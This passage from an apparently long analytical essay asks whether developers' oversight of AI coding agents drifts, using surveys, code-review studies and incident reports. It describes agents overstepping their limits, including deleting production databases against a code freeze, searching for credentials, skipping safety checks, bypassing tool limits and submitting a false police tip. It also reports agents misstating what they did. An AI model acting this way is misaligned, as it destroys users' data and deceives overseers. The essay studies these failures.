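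Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorize actions while a longer plan is under way. This shows that supervising an agent is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it.

Losing familiarity with the code is enough to make a developer reluctant to go back. Suppose the shop developer returns to Manual mode after eight months in bypass mode. The agent has written most of the recent code, so the prompts refer to scripts she has never opened and tables she did not know existed. To judge a command, she would first have to read the code behind it, which takes much longer than it would have in March. If she approves without reading, the prompts only slow her down, and she has good reason to turn them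 off again.

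## How deadlines and teams change what counts as acceptable

A bypass flag or a saved rule starts as one person's choice, but colleagues can copy it. Suppose the shop developer shows her setup at a team meeting in September, and two colleagues adopt it that afternoon. In October, management asks everyone to deliver twice as many changes by spring, a goal based on what the fastest people already deliver. Another developer still reads every permission prompt and finishes last most weeks, so by December he has copied the settings too.

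Nobody in this story proposes lowering the standard, which fits Barkett and colleagues' point that normalization of deviance does not require villains. The evidence for the individual steps is uneven, because researchers have measured how agents spread between colleagues and how code review changed under an output target, but nobody has tracked a permission setting as it passed through a team.

### How setups spread between colleagues

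Colleagues seem to influence who starts using an agent. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) followed Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026, as GitHub's Copilot CLI became available to them. Each week, they looked at the engineers who had not yet tried the tool and checked whether the people around them had used it in the previous two weeks. An engineer's odds of trying it were 216 percent higher if more than a quarter of the engineers under the same manager's manager had used it than if none had. The odds were 82 percent higher if the engineer's own manager had used it.

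The study compared engineers in the same week and the same broad division, so a company-wide announcement cannot explain the result. Teams that do similar work might still adopt a tool at the same time without imitating each other. The study does not cover permission settings.

Developers also copy skills, which are packaged instructions for agents on a particular kind of task. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) found that of 2,462 skills developers had reused from a public registry, 1,841 were nearly word-for-word copies. Of the 1,295 copies that nobody edited, 40 percent lacked at least one later change to the original. About 12 percent of the skills in developers' own repositories included a field for the tools the skill may use, so copying a skill can also copy permissions.

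*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) reports that 10.1 percent of 6,145 agent configuration files in public repositories exactly duplicated a file in an unrelated repository. In three quarters of the matching pairs, the two files belonged to different organizations. Madatha works for a company and proposes a tool for managing such files, but counting exact duplicates requires little interpretation. Most of these files give the agent instructions, though, and few contain allow rules.

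Permissions could spread the same way, because a team can commit a shared Claude Code settings file that applies to everyone working in the repository. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that these files show which actions an agent may take on its own, and that some developers also publish their personal settings. Researchers could therefore check when a broad permission rule first appeared and who copied it. Until someone does, the claim that permission shortcuts spread is an inference from the fact that tools and instructions do.

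Habits may also spread through demonstrations. In *Maybe We Need Some More Examples* (2025), an interview study of an earlier generation of AI coding tools at a large software company, developers valued teammates' demonstrations because they showed exactly how to do a task the team often had. One frequent user worried about being "left behind" by more productive colleagues. But working in the same team evidently does not give everyone the same habits, since the researchers set out to interview pairs of developers from similar settings, one who used the tools often and one who did not, and had no trouble finding them.

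### What a target for output does to checking

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its developers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the work of 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month.

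| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer commented | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | About 19% | About 84% |

Such a target leaves less time for supervision, even if nobody mentions it. By the end, the developers were active on about 15 days a month, one more than before, and their pull requests per active day had risen from roughly 1.5 to 2.9. If each pull request took 30 permission prompts (an invented number), someone who approved every action would go from 45 prompts a day to almost 90. He and colleagues did not record permission settings, so the idea that people met the target by turning prompts off is only an inference.

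They did measure code review, in which a colleague reads finished code before it joins the shared project. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Among the pull requests that a person reviewed, the share approved without a comment rose from about 56 to 69 percent. A silent approval is not necessarily careless, because a good change may need no comment. But the median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month while their silent approvals roughly doubled, which suggests that reviewers had run out of time.

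It is harder to say how much of this was due to production pressure. Output barely changed when the company announced the target, then rose later as individual developers started using AI and used it more. A large increase in AI-written code would have strained reviewers even without a target, and the study has no comparison company that lacked one. The company also chose to bring in automated reviewers, and late in the study it began approving some pull requests automatically. Those were deliberate changes of standard rather than drift. The growth in silent approvals looks more like drift, since He and colleagues do not report any decision that people should review less thoroughly.

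Open-source projects, where no employer sets a target for everyone, changed less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code review in public AI research repositories. From early 2024 onward, another person reviewed near 80 percent of pull requests without detectable AI use. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted pull requests, but weighting the results by contributor eliminated this gap.

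Among "fleet operators", the contributors with the most automated work, the share of work that was reviewed fell below 30 percent. It had been only about 50 percent in early 2024, before agents were in use, so these contributors already worked with less review than others. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on all kinds of pull requests, including those without AI. Review may therefore have become less thorough in open source too, but AI-written code does not inevitably lead people to stop reviewing.

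### What a flat revert rate leaves out

At the company with the target, the share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly. He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, since developers would probably have reverted more changes if less review had let many more serious faults through.

But the share can stay flat while the number of faults grows. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold, less than the 1.8-fold rise in all pull requests. Developers often repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one, and bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall. Without records from the company's issue tracker, He and colleagues could not tell whether those fixes addressed old faults or new ones. They did find that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than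 with a new feature.

Someone also has to notice a fault before reverting the code, and fewer people were reading the code. Code that works but will be hard to maintain seldom leads to a revert. For agents that run without approval, the largest gap is that reverts concern only the code, so the count would not change if an agent leaked a customer list while working.

Doubled output and a flat revert rate are not enough to establish whether the missing reviews were necessary, but a manager who sees those figures could easily conclude that they weren't.

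### Whether careful people look slow

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers at a large software company and 2,590 survey responses. Among respondents who could compare with the time before AI-assisted coding, 42 percent felt pressure to review faster more often, and 13 percent less often. Similarly, 47 percent said their reviews more often fell short of the thoroughness they wanted, and 19 percent said this happened less often. One interviewee complained that people "want an approval, they don't want a review". Another mentioned having to merge three pull requests a week, a measure that gives developers no credit for stopping a colleague's bad change.

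The same survey gives little sign that strict reviewers are coming into conflict with their colleagues. Similar shares of respondents reported more friction (25 percent) and less friction (23 percent) over how rigorous reviews should be. The survey also found no clear rise in pull requests merged without a review the respondent had wanted to give. Some people had become stricter. 56 percent said they now put more effort into checking that a change solves the right problem, and one interviewee gave every pull request the scrutiny he would give an intern's.

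The survey's results support the claim that developers feel hurried, but they do not show that careful people lose standing. The survey also cannot test the idea of drift if both more friction and less friction count as signs of it. Someone who believes in drift could count less friction as a sign by arguing that friction disappears once everyone has accepted the lower standard.

Deadlines affect how people handle permission prompts as well as how they review code. Besides the interviewee who read nothing when he had three hours to deliver, Salerno and colleagues quote another who often approves requests without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something". However, workplaces can evidently raise standards too, since 30.8 percent of their survey respondents said they are more careful with permissions at work than on personal projects.

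### Careful with code, less careful with actions

A team may have a strict norm for reviewing code but none for reviewing what agents do. In the survey Wu and colleagues ran in August and September 2026, about half the respondents said they carefully review most or all of the code their agents write. Of these, 61 percent often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the other respondents, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

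One type out of seven is a low threshold, and it can be sensible to approve a familiar, harmless request without a close look. Wu and colleagues also did not ask about allow rules, so some respondents may never have seen certain prompts. But some of the actions were risky. 21 percent of respondents often let agents read passwords or other sensitive files without a close look, and 36 percent often let them access the internet or outside services without one.

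Developers who compared the old and new versions of the code line by line were more careful about four of the seven types, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that such a comparison gives people something concrete to check. Another possible reason for the gap between code and actions, which nobody has tested, is that colleagues can see a pull request and who approved it, whereas a permission prompt appears on one person's screen.

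Developers who gave their agents more autonomy did not report reviewing actions more closely before approval or using more safeguards. Wu and colleagues compared autonomy in 11 kinds of work with approval of the seven action types. In 48 of the 77 combinations, more autonomy was associated with more approval without close review, and no combination showed a statistically significant association in the opposite direction. They also tested 110 combinations of autonomy and safeguards, such as restricted access, and found no significant association.

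Differences between developers accounted for 27.6 percent of the variation in autonomy, and differences between activities for only 2.1 percent. This could mean that individual habit matters most, or that teams have different norms, which would show up as individual differences in a survey of developers from different teams. Researchers would have to survey whole teams to separate the two.

### Why people who know of incidents may check less

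Wu and colleagues asked respondents whether they knew of any security or privacy incident or concerning practice involving agents, such as generated code with a password written into it. Surprisingly, of the 147 who knew of one, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of the 46 who reported none.

The odds were therefore 103 to 44 in one group and 20 to 26 in the other, an odds ratio of about 3. The ratio fell only to 2.76 when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents and how they had joined the survey. The 95 percent confidence interval is 1.32 to 5.78, so the association could be modest or very strong.

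Exposure is the most obvious explanation. Heavy users see more prompts, tire of them and also hear about more incidents. The adjustment accounts for part of this, but two people who have used agents daily for a year may still differ greatly in how many agents they run at once and how many prompts they answer. The causation could also be reversed, because someone who approves commands without reading them is more likely to have an incident to report.

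The question's wording also allows for a team effect, because a "concerning practice" could be something the respondent's own colleagues do. A developer on a careless team would see more such practices and might adopt them. That would be close to what Vaughan describes, but the survey has no data on teams.

Some of the association may come from how people answer surveys. A candid person may admit both to knowing of bad practices and to following them, and some people tick more boxes than others. The result held when Wu and colleagues removed 12 respondents who had given identical answers for every action type, but this excludes only the most obvious cases.

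Recruitment adds more uncertainty. The researchers kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, suspected bots and people who answered implausibly fast. Most of the rejected responses came from social media and referrals. Results from those sources pointed in the same direction as results from Prolific, a paid survey platform, but some estimates from the social media group were too imprecise to rule out no effect. The comparison group also had only 46 members. If six more of them had said they often approve without close review, the unadjusted difference would not have been statistically significant.

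A similar pattern appeared among the 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. They approved six of the seven action types without close review more often than other developers did. This would be alarming if the approvals affected the safety-critical systems themselves, but the survey did not match each approval to the system it affected. Someone who works on a medical device may use agents mainly for its test scripts or its website, and may rely on later safety checks that the survey did not capture.

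Even a much larger survey of this kind could not show drift, because each person answers only once. Suppose a developer used to approve nine requests in ten without reading them, then heard about a deleted database and began approving only six in ten that way. She would probably still say that she "often" approves without close review, so researchers would count her among those who know the danger and ignore it, even though she had become more careful. To detect a change, they would have to question the same people repeatedly or compare their approval records from before and after they learned of an incident.

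### Who can see what the agents did

Structural secrecy can arise in a software team because the developer sees the commands, the reviewer sees the finished code, and the manager may see only the number of merged pull requests. If an agent tries and fails to delete a production table, the finished code will contain no trace of the attempt, so nobody else will know about it unless the developer mentions it.

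Logs could fill this gap, but only 20 percent of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they keep or audit them, while 63 percent said they require approval or warnings before risky actions. Teams that rely on approval without keeping logs cannot easily tell how well it works, because they have no record of which dangerous commands people refused or let through.

The remaining 80 percent may still have records, because coding agents often save a history of each session and security departments may collect logs that developers never look at. Of Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 57.9 percent wanted persistent information or audit logs. The 20 percent figure also does not prove the claim, drawn from Vaughan's theory, that danger signals fail to reach people who could act on them. Testing that claim would require comparing what the agents' logs contain with what managers and security staff know.

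Teams also rely on indirect evidence about what their agents do. Some developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Tests are good evidence about the behavior they cover, but they usually do not record which files an agent read or which server it contacted. At the online shop, the manager could accurately report that all tests passed, output had doubled and the revert rate was flat, even while four people were running agents in bypass mode with the production password loaded.

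## What recorded incidents show about drift

An incident supports the drift account only if people had a safety standard in force, had already departed from it without noticing any harm, and had grown more accepting of such departures before the failure. They might, for instance, have given the agent wider access or explained away a warning. If one of the shop's agents emptied the orders table, the write-up would probably mention bypass mode, but that alone wouldn't show normalization of deviance, because using it could just as well have been one bad decision on a busy day.

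An incident shows drift only if a standard already existed, people had departed from it before without harm, and they had grown more accepting of those departures. The standard has to come first because otherwise anyone can decide afterwards that the victim fell short of one. The earlier departures matter because people need uneventful experience to get used to. Growing acceptance is the hardest condition to establish, since someone who takes the same risk every week from the first day has not drifted, however long nothing goes wrong. The Challenger disaster meets all three conditions, but the evidence comes from documents that a presidential commission collected.

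Hindsight can also distort evidence recorded after a failure, because people then know which of their habits mattered and may see an ordinary shortcut as a warning they ignored.

### 290 public reports of damaged or exposed files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) draws on 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from issues filed on GitHub, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government list of security flaws. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. After labeling 100 reports by hand, they had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its output.

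Of the reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness with no demonstrated harm. Among the 207 incidents and attacks, 42 percent involved harm outside the project folder. Where the outcome was known, 40 percent involved losses that nobody could fully recover.

Zhong and colleagues count a failure of user review as a contributing cause in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had auto-approved the action. In 31, the user saw a prompt, such as `python3 setup.py`, that did not reveal what the command would do. These counts add up to 111, so six reports must have involved both. The researchers also blame the model in 168 reports and the product's safeguards in 218. Overlap among the three causes is to be expected, since an unreviewed command does harm only if something else has gone wrong too.

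None of these figures is an incident rate, because nobody counted the sessions without incidents. The collection's 97 reports about Claude Code and 28 about GitHub's Copilot do not show that Claude Code is more dangerous, since it may have had more users, or users more inclined to complain publicly. Harm that nobody notices rarely leads to a report. Of the reports that made the user's awareness clear, 83 percent involved harm that the user noticed immediately, but this probably reflects what people report more than how visible the harm usually is.

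The 80 auto-approved cases make up 28 percent of the reports, but they do not show how much auto-approve adds to the risk. That share would be unremarkable if 28 percent of all sessions ran on auto-approve, but alarming if only 5 percent did. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode in June 2026, but that figure covers only one product and dates from after the reports were collected.

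The larger problem in identifying drift is that "auto-approved" describes only the setting at the time of the damage. The user may have turned it on that morning or worked up to it over several months. In one case that comes closer to showing a history, a Cursor user switched off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project. This looks like a one-off shortcut that stayed in place, like the colleague's Python rule. Calling it drift would require knowing how long the protection had been off and whether the user had come to think it unnecessary.

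Zhong and colleagues also describe a more gradual path. When a sandbox blocks a legitimate command, some products offer to rerun it outside the sandbox, and after enough of these offers, people turn the sandbox off. That would be a good example of repeated exceptions weakening a standard, but the 41 reports in this category can't all be counted as cases of drift. They cover every kind of poor fit between sandboxes and real work, including damage inside a sandbox that was still on.

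### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, a platform for building software, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who had been testing the agent. According to Fortune (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning nothing in the live system was to change. SFist (2025) reports that he had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

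*Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* recounts that he had built the whole application inside Replit over nine days, using its agent and its database. The agent's access to the live data therefore came with the platform, and he did not grant it later by handing over a password. Replit did not yet automatically separate development and production databases.

The loss was temporary. The agent told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version was impossible, but he wrote in a post quoted by LatestLY that the rollback did work. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

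Drift happens to people, and in this case the agent broke a standard that Lemkin clearly had. He had told the model to observe a freeze, but the program did not enforce it. Evidence of drift would be earlier occasions when the agent changed something without showing him and he let it pass. Outsiders can't check for these because, as The Stack points out, Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. The Stack also doubts that a quickly built test project should be called production. If Lemkin saw it as an experiment, giving the agent a free hand may have been reasonable.

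Replit itself may be the better candidate for drift. The Stack mentions that other users had complained about the agent ignoring code freezes. If those complaints reached the company before July and it treated them as a nuisance, its response would resemble NASA's to the first eroded O-rings. Without the dates of the complaints, this is only a possibility.

When asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and admitted to a catastrophic failure. This explanation got a lot of attention, but it is poor evidence about the cause. A model generates such an explanation the same way it generates any other answer, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback. In 11 percent of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, the agent made false claims about what it had done.

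### Two production databases lost in 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a community that teaches data skills to more than 100,000 learners. He hosted its course platform on Amazon's cloud and managed it with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes servers and databases to match a written description. Normally, the command `terraform plan` first lists the changes, and `terraform apply` then carries them out.

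In early 2026, Grigorev was using Claude Code on a new laptop to set up a second site. He told the interviewer in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that he wanted the new site to share part of the old one's network to save money, which he now considers his first mistake. Commands meant for the new site could then affect the old one. In the decisive step, he let Claude Code run the plan and then apply it "instead of going through the plan manually", according to his post-mortem, as quoted by a commenter in dsr12's forum thread *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (2026). Fortune (2026) traces the database's deletion to a setup mistake on the laptop, which left the automation unable to distinguish the real system from duplicates it was supposed to remove.

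The command took down the platform and deleted two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboards. In a post reproduced in *Claude Code wiped entire production database*, Grigorev wrote that the automated snapshots were gone too. Amazon's support staff helped him recover the data within about a day. He changed his setup to prevent a repeat and now pays 10 percent more for Amazon's services, according to the title of his post-mortem.

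The standard in this case is that someone confirms the plan before applying it, which, as the commenter objected, is the whole point of having two steps. Grigorev knew this well because he teaches Terraform. He also told Rootly that he knew the project so well that running `terraform apply` "feels natural", and that he could make a change if someone woke him in the night. He was describing commands he ran himself, and the words "instead of" suggest that he normally did read the plan, although his ease sounds like the kind that comes before a lapse. The incident is a strong case of drift if he had already let the agent apply unread plans many times without trouble, but a single careless act by an expert if this was the first time.

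The other deletion took nine seconds. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, lifeof_jer describes how Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted his company's production database with a single request to Railway, the company's hosting provider. The same request removed all the backups that Railway kept with the database, so the agent must have had a credential that permitted both. He blames systemic failures at the two vendors.

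The "confession" in his title is the agent's list of the safety rules it had broken. The list establishes at most that the rules existed, and it has the same weakness as the Replit agent's account of panicking. Whether the case shows drift depends on when the agent first had access to production and whether it had broken such rules before without anyone minding. The deletion and the list establish neither, so the case can't count as drift on these facts.

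Both companies lost backups along with the data they were meant to protect, which allows for an explanation other than drift. A developer who believes a good backup exists can sensibly take more risks with an agent, so what looks in hindsight like a relaxed attitude may have been a mistaken belief about how easily the data could be restored.

### Anthropic's internal log

Anthropic, which can see many sessions, described an incident log in March 2026. Besides the deleted branches, the uploaded access token and the attempted production migrations, it gives several examples adapted from the log. One agent ran into a login error and began searching settings files for other credentials. Another, told to "cancel my job", picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A third agent's deployment failed its safety check, so the agent tried again with an option that skips the check.

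Anthropic attributes the incidents involving the branches, the token and the migrations to an overeager model. That may be right, but it explains only the agent's behavior, not the employees'. Anthropic does not say which permission settings the employees were using, how they came to use them, or whether they had tolerated smaller oversteps earlier. Some were evidently paying attention, since they refused what the agent proposed.

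One could instead apply the test to Anthropic. The company noticed danger signals, reviewed them, built a new check and released it knowing that it missed 17 percent of the real oversteps in its tests. Measuring the problem and publishing the result does not by itself rule out normalization, since NASA also reviewed its danger signals and formally accepted the risk. But NASA moved its limit each time worse damage appeared, and a single measurement can't show whether Anthropic's limit has moved. It would look like drift if Anthropic later tolerated a higher miss rate on the same kind of action because no disaster had followed. In March it was replacing bypass mode with something stricter, at least for the people who had been using that mode.

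### Real websites and a false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, reports that Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around a token or a fee to reach data, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that Anthropic gave neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts it had reviewed, so readers can't calculate an incident rate from this report either.

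The best-documented case began on July 18. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form, writing "I may have information regarding this case", according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7. They found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them.

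The delay was 81 days, so anyone counting clean runs at the end of August would have included this one. The spam label was also luck from Anthropic's point of view, and people tend to interpret that kind of luck as success.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic disclosed three of the cases on July 30, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth, from January, went unnoticed until August because it was in transcripts that the scan had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

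The security tests had a clear standard of no internet access, but departures from it went on for months without anyone knowing. People cannot come to accept departures they are unaware of, so this was a failure of detection. Calling it normalization would obscure the need for better detection.

The actions in the October report are harder to classify, because in some tests Anthropic had connected the models to the internet on purpose. Although the impact was minimal, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behavior. That response is the opposite of acceptance, but a skeptic might still ask why the announcement came ten weeks after the July disclosure, and whether anyone argued in the meantime that the remaining tests were safe enough. Minutes or emails from those weeks would be better evidence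 about drift than the incidents themselves.

The October cases are also less related to permission prompts than the database deletions are. The Philadelphia tip came from a browsing task in an evaluation, not from a developer who had grown tired of approving commands.

### No case meets the whole test

| Case | Standard in force | Earlier departures without noticed harm | Growing acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
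| Cursor user | Delete protection | Perhaps, while protection was off | Not shown |
| Replit | Freeze, and approval of changes | Not shown | Not shown |
| DataTalks.Club | Read the plan before applying it | Not shown | Ease with Terraform, but not clearly with the agent |
| Railway deletion | Safety rules for the agent | Not shown | Not shown |
| Anthropic's log | Stay within the user's request | Several oversteps, some of them caught | Not shown |
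| Anthropic's offline tests | No internet access | Yes, for months | No, since nobody knew |
| Anthropic's actions on live sites | No workarounds or sensitive forms | Yes, found in a later review | No, Anthropic suspended access |

None of the seven entries meets all the conditions. The DataTalks.Club incident comes closest among the deletions, and one more fact about Grigorev's earlier sessions could settle whether it meets them.

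Accounts of incidents usually describe the command, the damage and the repair. Most of what they leave out happened in the weeks before the failure. They seldom record when the person first used a risky setting, how many uneventful sessions followed, whether the agent had overstepped before, or what rule the person would have stated if asked the day before the failure.

This makes the result weak evidence against drift. If the shop developer's session in November had ended with an empty orders table, she might honestly have written in a post-mortem that she ran the agent in bypass mode with the production password loaded, forgot the password was there, and had since moved it. Readers would see a single careless act. She would leave out the folder of made-up products in March, the reporting tool in April and the separate branch in June, because none of them caused the deletion, and she might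 not remember them as steps toward anything.

A team could recover some of this history from the commits to its shared settings file. But those commits don't include "don't ask again" rules, where drift is most likely, so the dates of those decisions may be lost.

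## How to tell drift from justified trust

Incident reports rarely show how people's habits changed beforehand, and such a change can reflect either drift or justified trust. A developer who read every command in 2025 and reads almost none in 2026 may have let her standard slip, or she may have learned that agents had become reliable enough for most of her work.

### The case for checking less

Agents have improved. Inside Anthropic, their success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same months that people intervened less. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, a testing company hired by Anthropic, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. Even in bypass mode, the attacks succeeded an average of 0.09 percent of the time against Anthropic's latest models.

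Most actions also can't do much harm. In OpenAI's snapshot of Codex, 93 percent of actions stayed within the sandbox, and nine in ten of the mistakes that Tang and colleagues identified did no irreversible damage. By the break-even rule, a check is not worth making if the effort it takes outweighs the loss it prevents on average. Someone who stops reading routine prompts may catch more of the dangerous commands if they use the attention they save to check production migrations.

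Too much caution is also a mistake. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how people review agents' pull requests, warns that reviewers who trust agents too little may reject useful work despite sufficient evidence that it is good. Anthropic believes people still give its models less latitude than the models can handle, a gap that AgentLab's *Anthropic Research* calls a "deployment overhang". On this view, experienced users who turn on auto-approve are correcting excessive caution.

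This explanation is probably right for much everyday work, but it does not justify the shop developer's November session, because none of her earlier sessions had involved live orders.

### What each explanation predicts

According to *Plausible Is Not Enough*, people should match their trust to the quality of the code, the risk of the change, the credibility of the evidence and who is accountable. If people set an agent's permissions this way, the permissions should follow a different pattern than they would under drift.

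| What varies | Justified trust | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Possible loss | People check less where it is small and keep checking where it is large | Checking also fades where the loss is large |
| The agent's reliability | Checking follows error rates, so it differs between agents and tasks | Checking fades with repetition, whatever the error rate |
| Bad news | People tighten their settings | Settings stay as they are |
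| Deadlines | High-stakes checks continue | High-stakes checks lapse and may not return |

The agent's reliability can make a large difference to how much trust is justified. In the Trajectory Labs tests, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 percent of the time in Codex's full-access mode, about 200 times as often as against Anthropic's models in bypass mode. Anthropic paid for the tests, so a careful developer would look for other evidence too. But someone who runs both agents without checks on the same data is apparently not adjusting their trust to evidence of this kind.

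A deadline makes a developer's time more valuable, so skipping a low-stakes check before a release can be sensible, but a high-stakes check can still be worth doing. Suppose reading a production migration takes two minutes, or $3.33 of a developer's time, and a deadline makes that time ten times as valuable. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that reading the migration would prevent the loss of $50,000 worth of data, the check saves $50 on average and costs $33.

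A developer who stops reading approval prompts may also have moved to a sandbox or auto mode, which changes the protection and may improve it. A test for drift therefore has to count every check on an action, including automatic ones. It also has to assess each kind of action separately, because a developer can reasonably skip reviewing test commands but not migrations.

### A study of 400 code reviewers

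The most detailed evidence on how checking changes with experience is about code review. *Habituation at the Gate* followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents in public GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. They submitted 11,429 reviews over seven months ending in July 2025.

The researchers put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths. Approvals rose from 27.9 percent of reviews in the first tenth to 42.4 percent in the last, while requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. Inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Between the first and second halves of their reviews, 52 percent of reviewers became more approving, 28 percent became less approving and the rest did not change.

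To find out whether reviewers had become more lenient, the researchers collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same repositories. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' work less often than people's (30.7 percent against 37.8 percent). By June, the approval rate for human-written work had fallen to 29.1 percent, and the rate for agents' work was about 10 points higher.

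General leniency therefore cannot explain the rise. Better agents could, since they would also raise approvals of agents' work without affecting approvals of human-written work. Developers may also have started giving agents the easy fixes and keeping the difficult changes for themselves, which would make human-written pull requests harder to approve. The typical agent pull request did not get smaller, which is some evidence against this, but a short change can still be difficult.

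The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This includes time in the queue, so reviewers could have read each change faster while their backlog grew.

*Habituation at the Gate* offers three interpretations of reviewers' rising approval rates. Reviewers may have rationally come to trust agents that had done well. They may have had too much work, so they took longer and eventually approved. Or they may have got used to agents' code and stopped inspecting it closely. The researchers favor habituation, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. Those whose rate rose by more than 10 points left 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those with a stable rate commented about as much as before. The researchers argue that reviewers with well-founded trust would approve more often but inspect the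 code just as closely.

### Whether fewer comments mean less care

Comments record the faults that reviewers find, so their number depends on both the code and the reviewer's effort. Suppose reviewers comment on 80 percent of faults, and agents' pull requests improve from 1.26 faults each to 0.99. Comments then fall from 1.01 to 0.79 per pull request, even though reviewers are just as careful. Comments would fall by the same amount if pull requests still had 1.26 faults each but reviewers commented on only 63 percent of them.

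The link between rising approvals and falling comments does not distinguish drift from justified trust either. Reviewers normally have to explain a request for changes but not an approval, so a reviewer who finds fewer faults will approve more and comment less, whether the faults have disappeared or the reviewer has stopped looking for them.

The researchers acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality over time and that rising approval would be rational if agents had improved. They found that approvals followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which is some evidence against a general improvement in agents. But each reviewer's experience grew as the months passed, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate. Reviewers' experience could also improve the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*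 (2026) cites research showing that people who review agents' pull requests are often steering the agent rather than judging its work independently. With experience, they may learn which tasks to give it and how to describe them.

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, partly fills the gap with data from the same collection of pull requests and the same months. He checked whether later commits to a merged pull request's most-changed file included a revert within 90 days. The rate was 11.5 percent for human-written work and varied widely between agents. Here it is next to the changes in approval from the first to the second half of people's reviews:

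| Agent | Change in approval, all repeat reviewers (95% interval) | Change among people who reviewed several agents | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | +9.1 points (5.8 to 12.3) | +9.8 points | 12.5% |
| Devin | +3.8 points (−0.8 to 8.3) | +8.7 points | 14.5% |
| Codex | +1.8 points (−6.4 to 9.6) | +9.4 points | 6.1% |
| Cursor | −1.4 points (−14.8 to 10.3) | −10.3 points | 11.4% |

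People who reviewed several agents grew more approving of Codex and Devin by about the same amount, even though Devin's work was reverted more than twice as often as Codex's. If approval followed quality, it should have risen more for Codex. This is better evidence of habituation than the comment counts, but it is still weak because it rests on 75 reviewer-agent pairs, and reviewers could not yet know which changes would be reverted later. Kraishan also gives only one revert rate per agent for the whole period, so his figures do not show whether any agent improved over that time.

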